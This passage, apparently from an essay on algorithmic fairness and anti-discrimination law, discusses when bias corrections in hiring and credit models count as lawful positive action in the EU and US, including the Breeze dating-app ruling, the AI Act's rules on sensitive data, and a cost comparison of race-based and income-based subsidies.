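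Weerts and colleagues apply these conditions to algorithms and conclude that very few techniques could qualify as lawful positive action. When base rates differ, demographic parity and equalised odds both require treating people with similar scores differently, which goes beyond breaking ties. Applying an automatic adjustment to everyone also leaves no room for individual assessment. A human reviewer would help only if they had real power to change the decision.

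One proposal is that an employer might treat scores within, say, 0.05 of each other as equal and prefer candidates from the under-represented group within that range. But it is unclear whether a court would accept that a woman who scores 0.90 is as well qualified as a man who scores 0.92. The scores look precise even when the model is quite uncertain, which makes a tie harder to recognise.

Weerts and colleagues, like Kim, think that many corrections prevent discrimination and so don't need to meet these conditions. If a hiring model learned from the decisions of prejudiced recruiters, correcting its data gives nobody an advantage. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights took this view when the dating app Breeze asked whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute replied that this would not be preferential treatment,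 and that Breeze was obliged to act.

That argument works best when the records are wrong or the model is less accurate for one group. If the base rates really differ, as they mostly seem to in American credit, equalising acceptance rates does more than correct a measurement error. Weerts and colleagues warn that enforcing demographic parity without establishing the cause of a gap could overcorrect and become positive action.

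An institution also needs data on group membership to find such problems. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health, though not sex or age. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, use sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. Under either version, a company that is allowed to measure its errors by ethnicity must still meet the Court's conditions before it favours members of any group.

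### Where the law and the models pull apart

Many of the policies in the models are unlawful in both jurisdictions if the groups are racial. In some settings, the lender in Valdrighi and colleagues' model does best with a lower threshold for Black applicants. Somerstep and colleagues give each group its own scoring formula, and Penn and Patty's solution can require a job to be worth more to members of one group. A tie-break can't replace these policies in lending, because a bank that accepts every applicant above its break-even point doesn't have to choose between equally qualified applicants.

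The unequal treatment that these policies are meant to fix may also be illegal. Ho and Xiang note that American law bans statistical discrimination, such as the stricter standard for group B in Coate and Loury's model, even when the generalisation behind it is accurate. The law therefore bans both that hidden standard and, in most cases, the required acceptance rate meant to offset it.

Zhu's "common identity" rule avoids part of this conflict because it gives people with the same features the same score. But it relies on a model trained on data that record race, and Zhu says it is unclear whether the Supreme Court would accept this after *SFFA*. He argues that the Court should, based on his proof that fair and unfair situations can look identical once race is removed from the training data. In credit, the CFPB's commentary bars scoring systems from using any protected trait except age as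 a variable, which appears to rule out his method.

An American employer's affirmative action plan must be temporary. This creates another conflict, because some of the gaps in the models return as soon as the support ends.

Investment by income or neighbourhood avoids most of these problems, but it can cost more and achieve less. In the three-result hiring example, a payment of 0.18 to each member of B who qualified was just enough to bring the qualified share of B to 57%, the point at which employers relax their standard. Suppose that the groups are equally large, that 60% of B and 20% of A have low incomes, and that within each group the costs of qualifying don't depend on income.

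| Who can claim | Payment | Share of B qualified | Cost per 1,000 people in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of B | 0.18 | 58% | 104 |
| Everyone | 0.18 | 58% | 281 |
| People with low incomes | 0.18 | 51% | 98 |
| People with low incomes | 0.30 | 58% | 186 |

The lawful alternatives can still work, but they cost about 1.8 times as much with an income test and 2.7 times as much without one. If the government kept the payment at 0.18 and replaced the racial criterion with an income test, it would spend almost as much as before without changing what employers do, and B's qualified share would return to 40% when the payments stopped.
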